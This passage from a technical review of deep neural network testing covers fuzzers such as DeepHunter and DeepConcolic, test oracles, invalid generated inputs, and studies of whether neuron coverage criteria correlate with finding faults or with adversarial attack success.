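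DeepHunter, by Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), does more to keep the images meaningful. Of its eight transformations, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation can be used only once per image, because repeating them is more likely to make the image unrecognisable. Changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise can be repeated within a limit. If only a few pixels have changed, they may change by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may change by more than a fixed share of the brightness scale.

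The exception for a few pixels is risky for small images. If the limit were 2% of a 784-pixel digit, 15 pixels could turn fully white, which may be enough to close a gap and make a 3 look like an 8.

DeepHunter can use any of six coverage criteria to decide which images to keep: NC, *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), neuron boundary coverage (NBC), strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) and a new one, BKNC, which records the least active neurons in each layer. Xie and colleagues fuzzed seven image classifiers for 24 hours with each criterion, starting from images that the networks classified correctly. The coverage figures are averages over the seven networks, and the last column gives the total number of images that caused errors.

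| Criterion | Coverage of the seeds | Coverage after fuzzing | Images that caused errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| KMNC | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| NBC | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| SNAC | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| TKNC | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| BKNC | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

Larger increases in coverage did not correspond to more errors. KMNC rose by 47 points and BKNC by only four, but fuzzing guided by BKNC produced over 50% more errors. When NC guided DeepHunter on the classifier ResNet-20, no new image raised coverage after 24 batches. DeepHunter therefore kept altering the same batches instead of building on earlier changes, and it found practically no errors. The experiment did not include unguided fuzzing for comparison, so it can't establish whether raising coverage helps find errors.

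The conference version of *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fuzzer achieves higher coverage than TensorFuzz and DeepTest and finds more defects, of more varied kinds. *FuzzInsight* (2026) deals with the trade-off between efficiency and effectiveness in such fuzzers.

### Solving for an uncovered target

A fuzzer may run for days without activating a particular neuron. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* gives this as an argument for concolic testing, which alternates between running the network on concrete inputs and solving equations to find a new input.

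For each uncovered neuron, *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* first runs the existing tests and picks the one that comes closest to switching the neuron on. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the uncovered neuron computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.5). Before the ReLU, the test (0.2, 0.1) gives −1.2 and the test (0.5, 0.5) gives −0.5, so the method starts from (0.5, 0.5). A linear program then finds the nearest input at which this value reaches 0, which counts as on. That input is (0.75, 0.75), where each number has moved by 0.25. DeepXplore's coverage term has no gradient at (0.5, 0.5) because the ReLU outputs zero there. The linear program avoids this problem by using the value before the ReLU.

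Activations differ in scale between layers, so the method multiplies each layer's sums by a constant estimated from sample inputs before comparing neurons in different layers.

The program then checks whether each solution is valid. If a solution fails, the program tries again until it exceeds a resource limit, then records the target as failed. Its developers, who call the tool DeepConcolic, report that it can reach good coverage from a single input, while DeepXplore and DeepTest need a larger set. But it has to solve an optimisation problem for each new test. The table compares it with the other four generators.

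| Generator | How it changes the input | What guides it | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Gradient steps | Disagreement and an unused neuron | Other networks |
| DeepTest | Photo transformations | New neurons (NC) | Steering angle should barely change |
| TensorFuzz | Random noise | Distance from stored activations | Any condition the tester can program |
| DeepHunter | Photo transformations within limits | One of six criteria | Answer should stay the same |
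| DeepConcolic | Solving for a target | Uncovered target | Nearby inputs should get the same label |

### Deciding whether an output is wrong

Human labels are the most direct oracle, but labeling thousands of new inputs by hand is expensive. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. Most generators therefore reuse the seed's label and assume the change to the input was too small to alter the correct label.

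Some errors can be identified without a label. The numerical errors that TensorFuzz finds are one example, because a score that is "not a number" is wrong for any input. A 16-bit copy of a network is supposed to behave like the original, so a disagreement between them is a defect in the copying even if nobody knows the right answer.

DeepXplore's oracle is weaker, because none of its networks is the reference. When Pei and colleagues need a label, they take a majority vote, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right. They also argue that independently trained networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But their three digit classifiers all learned from the same 60,000 images, and their three driving networks from the same road videos, so a situation missing from the data would be missing for all of them.

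Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, a 2017 blog post from a company that makes testing tools for automated vehicles, points out that the networks may all fail together on something none of them has learned, such as driving on the left. The post also notes that some disagreements are harmless, so someone has to go through the disagreements by hand. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, and two networks may reasonably differ on when it is safe to start a turn. In a reply to the post, Pei and colleagues accepted that shared mistakes are a limitation.

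Comparing a network with a near-copy of itself may reveal no mistakes, even if both make many. Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to compare a digit classifier with copies trained slightly differently. When the training sets differed by one example, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 examples, it needed 257 steps on average to find one.

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. It replaces the missing right answer for each new input. Tian and colleagues required that a steering angle barely change when fog appears or the light dims. Demanding exactly the same angle would produce many false alarms, because a car can steer safely at slightly different angles. Their rule allows

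(recorded angle − angle for the changed image)² ≤ λ × (average squared error on the original images)

The recorded angle comes from the human driver, so the seeds still need labels. Chauffeur's average squared error was 0.06, with steering angles scaled so that 1 means 25 degrees. At λ = 5, the rule accepts a squared error of up to 0.3, which is an error of 0.55, or about 14 degrees, a large steering error.

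The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ. For rain there were 6,133 at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. The reported total of 6,339 errors uses λ = 5, and 4,112 of them come from one network, Rambo, in fog. The total therefore counts failing images and is a poor measure of how many separate faults the networks have.

Some transformations change the right answer, since a photograph rotated by 30 degrees, for example, may call for different steering. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors from a simple transformation only if the network's average error under it stayed close to its average error on the original images. This filter removes misleading rotations, but it would also hide weaknesses the tester would want to know about, such as steering badly on every blurred image. They did not apply the filter to rain, fog or the guided search. They inspected the reported errors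 by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, 46 of them from the guided search.

### Unrealistic tests

Ordinary programs often reject meaningless inputs, but a neural network accepts any input of the right shape. An animal classifier will name an animal even when shown a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. An image of a blue dog is unrealistic but valid. They cite an earlier study that found invalid inputs influence coverage measures such as neuron coverage.

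The researchers examined five generators. DeepXplore, adapted to test a single network, and DLFuzz, which adds noise, both change pixels and also try to raise NC. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a network that generates images. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing and bends its lines. Every image started as a 5, or as a pizza for ImageNet, and the tested network classified the altered version differently. Each generator supplied 100 images per digit task and 20 for ImageNet. Two of the 220 human judges assessed each image, and the researchers dropped images on which the two disagreed. In each cell below, the left figure is the share of images that people found valid, and the right figure is the share of those valid images that still showed the original object.

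| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable images. Of Sinvad's house numbers, 90% looked valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8% of the total revealed definite mistakes by the network. In the other valid images, the network may have read the new digit correctly. On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

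The true results are probably somewhat worse than those in the table, which omits the images the two judges disagreed on, about a quarter to a third of the house numbers. The study used only one starting class per task and 20 photographs per generator for ImageNet, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other classes.

Software can check validity with less effort than people can. The two checkers in the study use a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This network learned from the same training data as the tested network, so it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, and the checker rejects them. The checkers accepted 84% of the images overall and matched the human verdict 78% of the time.

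The checkers did much worse than that average in some cases. Of 93 DeepXplore digits on which the judges agreed, one checker accepted all 18 that people had rejected and rejected 60 of the 75 that people had accepted. DeepXplore had lightened the black background, a change that was absent from the checker's training data but doesn't stop anyone from reading a digit. On the photographs, both checkers accepted everything, including Sinvad images that people saw as meaningless patches. These checkers measure resemblance to the training data, so filtering with them can discard the unfamiliar but legitimate inputs that a tester most needs.

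Limiting the size of the change helps keep labels intact. Xie and colleagues report that 98% of the images from DeepHunter's transformations were valid and kept the seed's meaning. The drawback is that the tests stay close to existing photographs. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) recounts that the developers of DeepRoad, another driving-test generator, argued that DeepTest's simple fog and rain effects cannot simulate complex weather. Tian and colleagues accept that the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops would make real scenes differ from theirs.

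A Foretellix post called for tests that go much further from the training data but remain plausible. People painted on the side of a bus would be acceptable, but cars floating in the air would not. The post suggested having a network draw scenes from text descriptions. Pei and colleagues had tried starting DeepXplore from random pixels. It still found disagreements between networks, but the resulting inputs did not look like real images.

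Since then, test generation has shifted towards networks that produce whole images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) built 15 such generators and still relied on 364 people to judge whether the images were valid and had kept their labels. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise, and controls its output without a specially prepared data set. It reports realistic tests that expose more informative failures than those from earlier generators of this kind. Better images should reduce the number of unrecognisable tests, but someone still has to check the labels, since Sinvad's house numbers also looked real and most of them showed a different digit.

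## Checking whether better-covered test suites find more faults

Raising coverage is worth the effort only if test suites with higher coverage tend to expose more faults. Several groups have checked this on networks whose mistakes they already knew. Their results depend heavily on which inputs they used and what they counted as a fault.

### How to run the check

The check needs a trained network and a large pool of labelled inputs, such as a standard test set. It goes as follows:

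1. Run the network on the whole pool and sort the inputs it gets wrong into groups that seem to share a cause. Each group stands for one fault.
2. Draw many test suites of the same size from the pool at random.
3. For each suite, compute its coverage and count the faults that at least one of its tests reveals.
4. Correlate the two sets of numbers.
5. Repeat with other suite sizes, networks and criteria, because a single combination may give a fluke.

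Step 4 usually uses Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. The tester ranks the suites by coverage and then by faults found. If *n* is the number of suites, *d* is the difference between a suite's two ranks and there are no ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks are convenient here because nobody expects the number of faults found to rise linearly with coverage.

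The suites must be the same size because a larger suite reaches more targets and also runs into more faults, even if the two have nothing else to do with each other. Six invented suites show the effect:

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% | 9 |
| B | 100 | 42% | 7 |
| C | 100 | 44% | 8 |
| D | 1,000 | 70% | 31 |
| E | 1,000 | 72% | 29 |
| F | 1,000 | 74% | 30 |

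The positive correlation across all six suites (ρ = 0.66) comes entirely from the number of tests, so it is not good evidence for coverage. Within both the three small suites and the three large ones, ρ is −0.5.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied ordinary software and found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and the ability to detect faults once they held the number of tests fixed. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise conclude from studies of real programs that the link is weak. A weak correlation for neural networks would therefore not make their coverage criteria much worse than code coverage, although code coverage also identifies code that no test has run.

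### Failing inputs and distinct faults

Counting failing inputs is easier than counting faults, but it can rank test suites in the wrong order. Suppose a digit classifier reads every 4 with a closed top as a 9. A suite with 30 such 4s has 30 failing inputs but reveals only one fault. Another suite with five failing inputs may reveal five faults, which gives the developers much more information about what to fix.

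In an ordinary program, a fault is usually an identifiable piece of code that is wrong or missing. A neural network has no such piece of code, and researchers use "fault" to mean several things. Kim and colleagues, who reviewed NLC, list adversarial examples, ordinary wrong predictions, developers' coding errors and badly chosen training settings.

Researchers have two practical substitutes for a true count of faults. One is to cluster similar failing inputs and treat each cluster as a fault, which requires judging which inputs are similar. The other is to insert faults on purpose, producing mutants of the network, and count how many each suite exposes. The number of mutants is known exactly, but they may not resemble the faults that occur in practice. Kim and colleagues consider mutants a workable substitute because nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults.

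### What adversarial examples show about coverage

The first evidence for the finer criteria came from a simpler comparison in *DeepGauge*, where Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test images and found that coverage rose under their criteria. If adversarial examples count as faults, the criteria seem to respond to faults.

This does not settle whether better-covered suites find more faults, because adding tests can never lower coverage under these criteria. The comparison also doubled the suite from 10,000 images to 20,000, so size and content changed together. Any new inputs might have raised coverage, especially ones unlike the training data. Yuan and colleagues' control supports this, because neuron boundary coverage (NBC) rose even for altered images that caused no new mistakes.

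A fairer test would compare three suites of equal size: ordinary images, adversarial examples, and the ordinary images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations. If the noisy suite scored as high as the adversarial one, the criterion would be responding to unfamiliar inputs rather than to mistakes. Tests of transformers need this noise control too.

Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion isn't necessarily bad if it ranks a broad set of ordinary images above a set made up only of adversarial examples. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a failure covers less code than a thorough suite in which every test passes, so the adversarial set may likewise deserve a lower coverage figure.

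### Adversarial examples in every cell

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues offered a different explanation for the early successes. They found that adversarial examples were widespread in the cells that coverage criteria define, but natural images occupied few of those cells. They concluded that the fault detection credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for adversarial examples.

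Suppose a criterion defines 1,000 cells, natural images fall into 50 of them, and nearly every cell contains adversarial examples. A generator that pushes images towards wrong answers will find failures in almost any cell it reaches. If it also tries to reach new cells, coverage and failures will rise together, but it could have found just as many failures without leaving the original 50 cells.

In Pei and colleagues' digit experiment, DeepXplore found more disagreements between networks when its coverage term was switched off, which fits this explanation. The part of the search that targeted disagreements was evidently enough on its own.

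Natural mistakes are rare and thinly scattered, so a test that reaches a new cell seldom finds one. Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images in a natural test set. They called their study preliminary, and it left open whether coverage might predict distinct faults better than it predicts failing images.

### 210 correlations

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, ran the full check with natural images only. They used six pairs of a network and a data set:

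| Data set | Network | Accuracy | Test images it got wrong | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 87.85% | 1,215 | 85 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 12-layer network | 82.93% | 1,707 | 187 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
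| House numbers (SVHN) | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

To estimate the faults, they gathered the training and test images that each network misclassified. They ran each image through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and used 512 of its activations to describe the image. They added the correct label and the tested network's wrong answer. One algorithm compressed these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions, and another clustered images that lay close together. They dropped images that belonged to no cluster, between 3% and 9% of the misclassified test images. They tried more than 500 settings of these algorithms for each pair and chose among them using two standard quality scores and by inspecting the clusters.

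They then checked whether a cluster behaves like a single fault. They took the ten largest clusters from each of two CIFAR-10 networks, and for each cluster they retrained the network with 85% of the cluster's images added to the training data. If the images in a cluster were misclassified for the same reason, this should also help with the remaining 15%. The original networks had misclassified all the clustered images. The retrained networks got on average 67% and 69% of the remaining images in the cluster right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters.

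The difference is large enough to suggest that the clusters are meaningful. The 28% and 30% are harder to interpret. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault partly fixes related ones, but retraining alone probably accounts for some of the gain. They selected these images because one particular network got them wrong, and another network trained on nearly the same data would probably get some of them right.

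For each pair, they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes: 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images. They tested seven criteria: neuron coverage (NC), *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), NBC, strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) and the two versions of surprise coverage. Six pairs, seven criteria and five sizes make 210 correlations. The table shows how many were positive and statistically significant, meaning that a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time.

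| Criterion | Positive and significant correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| KMNC | 5 |
| TKNC | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| NC | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |

In total, 18 of the 210 results were positive and statistically significant. About five would be expected by chance if coverage and faults were unrelated, so there may be some real association, but no criterion showed it consistently. In LeNet-1, for example, NBC's correlation with faults was −0.30 for suites of 100 images and 0.32 for suites of 200.

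Counting significant results makes the relationship look weaker than it is, because with 60 suites a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant. For TKNC, all 20 correlations in the two MNIST pairs, the Fashion-MNIST pair and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network were positive, with an average of 0.17. The averages for the same four pairs were 0.12 for KMNC and 0.09 for NC. Aghababaeyan and colleagues say in one place that there is no correlation and in another that the relationship is weak at best, and the second description fits their numbers better. Even a correlation of 0.17 would account for only about 3% of the variation in the suites' ranking by faults.

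Some of the weakness may come from the design. Random suites of equal size tend to have similar coverage, so the experiment shows whether small chance differences in coverage predict faults, but not whether a suite built for high coverage would find more. A suite of 100 images also contains only about 12 to 17 wrong answers at these networks' error rates, and that count varies by three or four between suites by chance, so no measure could predict it closely at that size.

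The study's settings also matter. The researchers set *k* to 1,000 for KMNC, so a suite of 100 images could not score above 10%. They tried one setting per criterion, following earlier papers. They left out sign-sign coverage, whose software gave execution errors on most of the networks, and did not include NLC. The two networks for recognizing digits also had low accuracy for their task. Byun and colleagues trained a LeNet on the same data to 98.86% accuracy on held-out digits.

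When Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the share of failing images instead of faults, they found no significant correlation with coverage either. The negative result therefore doesn't depend on their clustering method.

### Diversity of the images

The same experiment included geometric diversity, a measure that doesn't use the tested network. VGG-16 converts each image in a suite into a feature vector, and geometric diversity is the squared volume of the shape these vectors span. It is large when the images differ and close to zero when two of them are nearly alike.

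With only two features, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square with an area of 1, so their geometric diversity is 1. The images (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) span a thin parallelogram with an area of 0.1, and their diversity is 0.01.

Geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with faults in all 30 configurations. In the four pairs averaged above, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 and averaged 0.31. A simpler measure, the spread of each feature around its mean, had a significant correlation in ten of the 30. Geometric diversity was usually three to five times faster to compute than the coverage criteria. Suites with more varied images did not generally have higher coverage, as only 13 of the 175 correlations between geometric diversity and coverage were positive and significant.

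This is the strongest result in the study, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. The first is that the study used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to group failures into faults. A suite whose images are spread widely in that feature space may hit more clusters partly because the clusters are regions of the same space. Coverage criteria use the tested network's own neurons, so they don't have this advantage.

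Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by clustering the entire test set for two of the pairs and counting how many clusters each suite reached. They found no significant positive correlation between this count and faults in any of eight configurations. That is reassuring, but reaching many clusters is not the same as having high geometric diversity. A more direct test would measure diversity with a different feature extractor from the one that defines the faults.

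The other reason is that the results are surprisingly steady. Estimates from 60 suites normally scatter by about 0.12 around the true correlation, and the NC figures do vary widely, from −0.22 to 0.29 in the four pairs. If the true value for geometric diversity were 0.31, roughly three in ten estimates should have fallen below 0.25 and failed the significance test, but none did. An independent repetition would help show how far to trust the geometric diversity figure.

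A correlation of 0.31 is also modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in the suites' ranking. It is a reason to prefer varied images when choosing tests, but it is too weak to predict how many faults a given suite will find.

### Paths chosen for their link to failures

Some studies report a much stronger link between coverage and failures. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) reports a strong correlation between coverage of critical paths and the number of failed tests. The method uses layer-wise relevance propagation, as Xie and colleagues' NPC does, to find the neurons that contribute most to each decision. It then ranks these neurons by how suspicious they are, using formulas that compare a neuron's behaviour in passing and failing tests. Engineers use the same formulas to find suspicious lines in ordinary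 programs.

To test the suspicious paths, Hashemifar and colleagues altered correctly classified images step by step. Each step followed the gradient that increases the activation of suspicious neurons, working through the network in stages and keeping the earlier neurons on the path active. Their largest network, with 1.25 million parameters, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. It got only 25.5% of the altered images right when they targeted its 10 most suspicious neurons, and 15.0% when they targeted 50. The best version of the method had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for an earlier tool that considers neurons individually.

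These results support the claim that the method can find neurons whose activation leads to mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that coverage of critical paths predicts how good a test suite is. The researchers selected the paths for their association with failures and then built inputs to activate them. Li and colleagues' objection applies because the search raises both coverage and failures. The detection rate also counts misclassified images as faults, and many of them may have the same cause.

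To avoid these problems, researchers could identify the suspicious paths using one set of images. They could then draw equal-sized suites of other, unaltered images and check whether the suites that cover more of those paths reveal more distinct faults.

### Coverage of the inputs

Other positive results come from criteria that divide up the inputs instead of the neurons. Byun and colleagues defined manifold combination coverage using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They divide the range of each number into intervals that contain equal shares of the training data. Coverage is the share of all combinations of these intervals that the tests reach.

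In an illustration with handwritten digits, an autoencoder compresses each image into two numbers with ten intervals each, which gives 100 combinations. A test suite with no 2s or 6s covered 34 of them. The autoencoder can also turn numbers back into images, and some of the uncovered combinations produced 2s and 6s, which showed what the suite was missing. An uncovered neuron doesn't show a tester which kinds of input are missing.

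They used seven numbers with five or six intervals each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 combinations. They trained nine networks, three each for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and steering from Udacity's road images. For each criterion, they went through a large pool of images in a fixed random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to 10,000 images. The pools included corrupted digits and photographs, and road images recorded in different circumstances from the training data, but no adversarial examples.

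The comparison with random selection came out differently for each task:

| Task | Share of failing tests, random suites | Share of failing tests, finer manifold coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | about 11% | 7% to 8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 11% | 11% to 12% |
| Steering | 16% to 17% | 40% to 65% |

Manifold coverage helped a great deal on the road images, made no difference on the photographs and did worse than random selection on the digits. Byun and colleagues attribute the result on road images to the difference between the training and test data, which helps criteria that favour unfamiliar inputs. On digits and photographs, none of the criteria that count neurons or sections of their activation ranges was meaningfully better than random selection. Distance-based surprise coverage beat it in most cases.

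Li and colleagues' objection does not apply to this design, because nothing in it searches for wrong answers. The design also compares suites built for high coverage, whereas Aghababaeyan and colleagues used random suites. But it counts failing inputs, and 1,000 failures on similar stretches of road may come from one fault. The suites also sometimes differed in size, because some criteria ran out of new targets before reaching the limit.

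Byun and colleagues also retrained each network with the selected tests and measured how much it improved, as a substitute for counting faults. They reasoned that tests with many copies of one fault should help less. On average, suites chosen with a coverage criterion produced slightly better networks than random suites did. Manifold coverage did worse than the neuron-based criteria on this measure, and no criterion was consistently best.

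Kim and colleagues describe a similar criterion, input distribution coverage (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023), as strongly correlated with fault detection. This criterion also compresses the inputs with an autoencoder and counts combinations of the resulting features. Even if the correlation holds up, it supports measuring how varied the inputs are, as geometric diversity does, but is not evidence that activating more neurons finds more faults.

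### Small image networks and newer evidence

All these networks were small, even for their time. Byun and colleagues' largest has under a million parameters and Hashemifar and colleagues' has 1.25 million, whereas the VGG16 image classifier has 138 million. The LeNet design dates from the 1990s. All three studies used images, and none included a transformer. Aghababaeyan and colleagues say their approach needs further experiments on text and audio. The weak correlations for neuron-based criteria and the better ones for diversity may not carry over to the networks that companies deploy now.

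The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists at least ten empirical studies that compare coverage with error detection, mutation scores, robustness, fairness and input diversity. Some examine what happens when testers deliberately raise coverage, as Harel-Canada and colleagues and Dong and colleagues did. That is a separate question from whether a given suite's coverage predicts the faults it finds.

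In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues cite earlier negative findings but don't rerun the correlation study. They write that work on coverage has done little or nothing to evaluate mistakes other than adversarial examples. That overstates the gap, since Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only natural images, and Byun and colleagues also avoided adversarial images. But Kim and colleagues are right that the field lacks a shared set of real faults, so each group's results depend on how it defines a fault. Their experiment with mutants compared only two suites, too few to measure a correlation.

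A new study could combine the strengths of these designs. It could use mutants, which give a known number of faults, and build suites of equal size from natural images to have low, medium and high coverage, since random suites vary too little in coverage. It could also measure each suite's geometric diversity, using features that are not used to define the faults, to show whether coverage adds anything to choosing varied inputs.

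## Checking whether raising coverage improves the tests or the network

Deliberately raising coverage might help in two ways. The new tests might make the network fail more often, which exposes more problems, or retraining the network on those tests might make it more robust, so that small changes to an input no longer alter its answers. The first benefit doesn't guarantee the second, because a test can reveal a weakness without helping to fix it. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups checked for both benefits on image networks and found little sign of either.

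### Adding coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard attacks, which are methods for producing adversarial examples, and added a term that raises neuron coverage (NC). By changing the weight of the term, they could see what happened to the failures as coverage became more important. The first attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image step by step in the direction that increases the network's error, and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The second, Carlini-Wagner (CW), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. With the coverage term, CW minimises

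size of the change + α × (distance from a wrong answer) + λ × (unevenness of each chosen layer, added up)

The tester sets λ, the weight on coverage. Unevenness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares a layer's activations with a perfectly even spread. If neuron *i* supplies a share *p*(*i*) of the total activation in a layer of *n* neurons, then

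unevenness = sum of *p*(*i*) × ln(*n* × *p*(*i*))

If four neurons in a layer have activations of 7, 1, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the unevenness is 0.45. With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the unevenness is 0.11. After scaling within the layer, one neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.2 in the first case and three do in the second, so the more even spread raises neuron coverage (NC) from 25% to 75%.

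The eight networks were four digit classifiers, two classifiers of small CIFAR-10 photographs (ResNet56 and DenseNet121) and two versions of the DAVE-2 driving network. Each suite started as 100 random images with every class equally represented. Harel-Canada and colleagues then altered the images, varying the attack settings, target layers and λ to produce 2,095 suites. They measured attack success, the share of altered images that the network got wrong. For the driving networks, they sorted steering angles into two-degree intervals so an angle could count as right or wrong.

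| Weight on coverage (λ) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

The attack generally succeeded less often the more it favoured coverage, but about 23% of the suites still had 100% attack success.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also correlated NC with attack success for each of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. Only two correlations were positive and at least 0.7, the level they defined as strong. Both came from the CW attack on the same ten-layer digit classifier, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, but a threshold of 0 gave −0.67. Of the other 62 combinations, 33 had negative correlations, 21 had positive correlations below 0.7, and eight had no value, probably because attack success did not vary.

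They conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. The correlations support the weaker conclusion that NC has no consistent relationship with attack success. Most were weak, only one was strongly negative, and seven of the eight averages, one for each combination of attack and threshold, lay between −0.08 and 0.10. In ResNet56, NC and attack success rose together at every threshold above 0, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 in five of the six cases.

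### Natural images and balanced answers

A suite of failing tests is less useful if the images are unrecognisable or the network gives nearly all of them the same answer, so Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked for both problems.

Two scores that rely on another image network measured how natural the images look. The Inception Score is high if that network recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the network's activations on the altered images with those on the originals, so a lower value means more natural images. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so these results cover only the other four networks.

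To measure balance, they borrowed Pielou's evenness from ecology, where it describes how evenly a population is divided among species:

evenness = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over the classes) / ln(number of classes)

Here *p* is the share of images that the network assigns to a class. Evenness is 1 if all classes receive equal shares and 0 if one class receives every image. With ten classes, it is 0.70 if five classes receive equal shares and the other five receive none.

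| Property | Strong correlations in the hoped-for direction | Correlations in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance across classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The naturalness result is the clearest of the three. Higher NC was correlated with higher FID, meaning less natural images, in 24 of 32 cases, and six of those correlations were 0.75 or more. The other eight correlations in the table are negative, although Harel-Canada and colleagues write that increasing NC invariably increases FID. At a threshold of 0.2, one suite had an NC of 0.29 and an FID of 0.10. Another had a slightly higher NC of 0.33 but was much more distorted, with an FID of 2.96.

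The evidence is mixed. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and how evenly the network's answers were spread across classes, 39 were positive, though usually weak, so higher coverage did not generally make the answers more lopsided. The case for a harmful effect comes mainly from one experiment on digits. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured NC separately for 100 images of each digit, at ten thresholds. The 8s tended to have the highest coverage and the 6s the lowest. The researchers then altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to increase NC. Coverage rose by about 40%, and 45% of the network's answers became "8".

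The attack apparently raised coverage simply by making other digits resemble the class that activates the most neurons. The reported evenness of 0.26 for this suite must be a mistake, because the formula gives at least 0.30 whenever one of ten classes receives 45% of the answers, but the 45% share still shows the imbalance. *NCCR* (2025) supports this explanation. It recorded activations for 1,000 images sorted by class, and images of the same class produced very similar activations. Different classes should therefore have different normal levels of NC, which is why the paper calls blindly raising NC unreasonable.

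### Objections to the experiment

Attack success counts failing images rather than distinct faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues treated attack success as interchangeable with defect detection and did not group the failures by cause.

Some of the decline in attack success also comes from the method itself. The attack optimizes two objectives but can change the image only by a limited amount, so giving more weight to one leaves less room for the other. Adding a coverage term to DeepXplore likewise reduced the number of disagreements it found. This is a drawback for anyone using such a search, but it does not show that high-coverage inputs are worse at revealing faults.

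The way the added term raises coverage is another problem. A suite can reach high NC if different images activate different neurons, which is closer to what a tester wants. The term instead works on each image separately and pulls all the neurons in a layer towards the same activation, which makes each image tend to activate many neurons at once. It does not look for behaviour that earlier tests missed, whereas DeepXplore targets a neuron that no saved test has activated.

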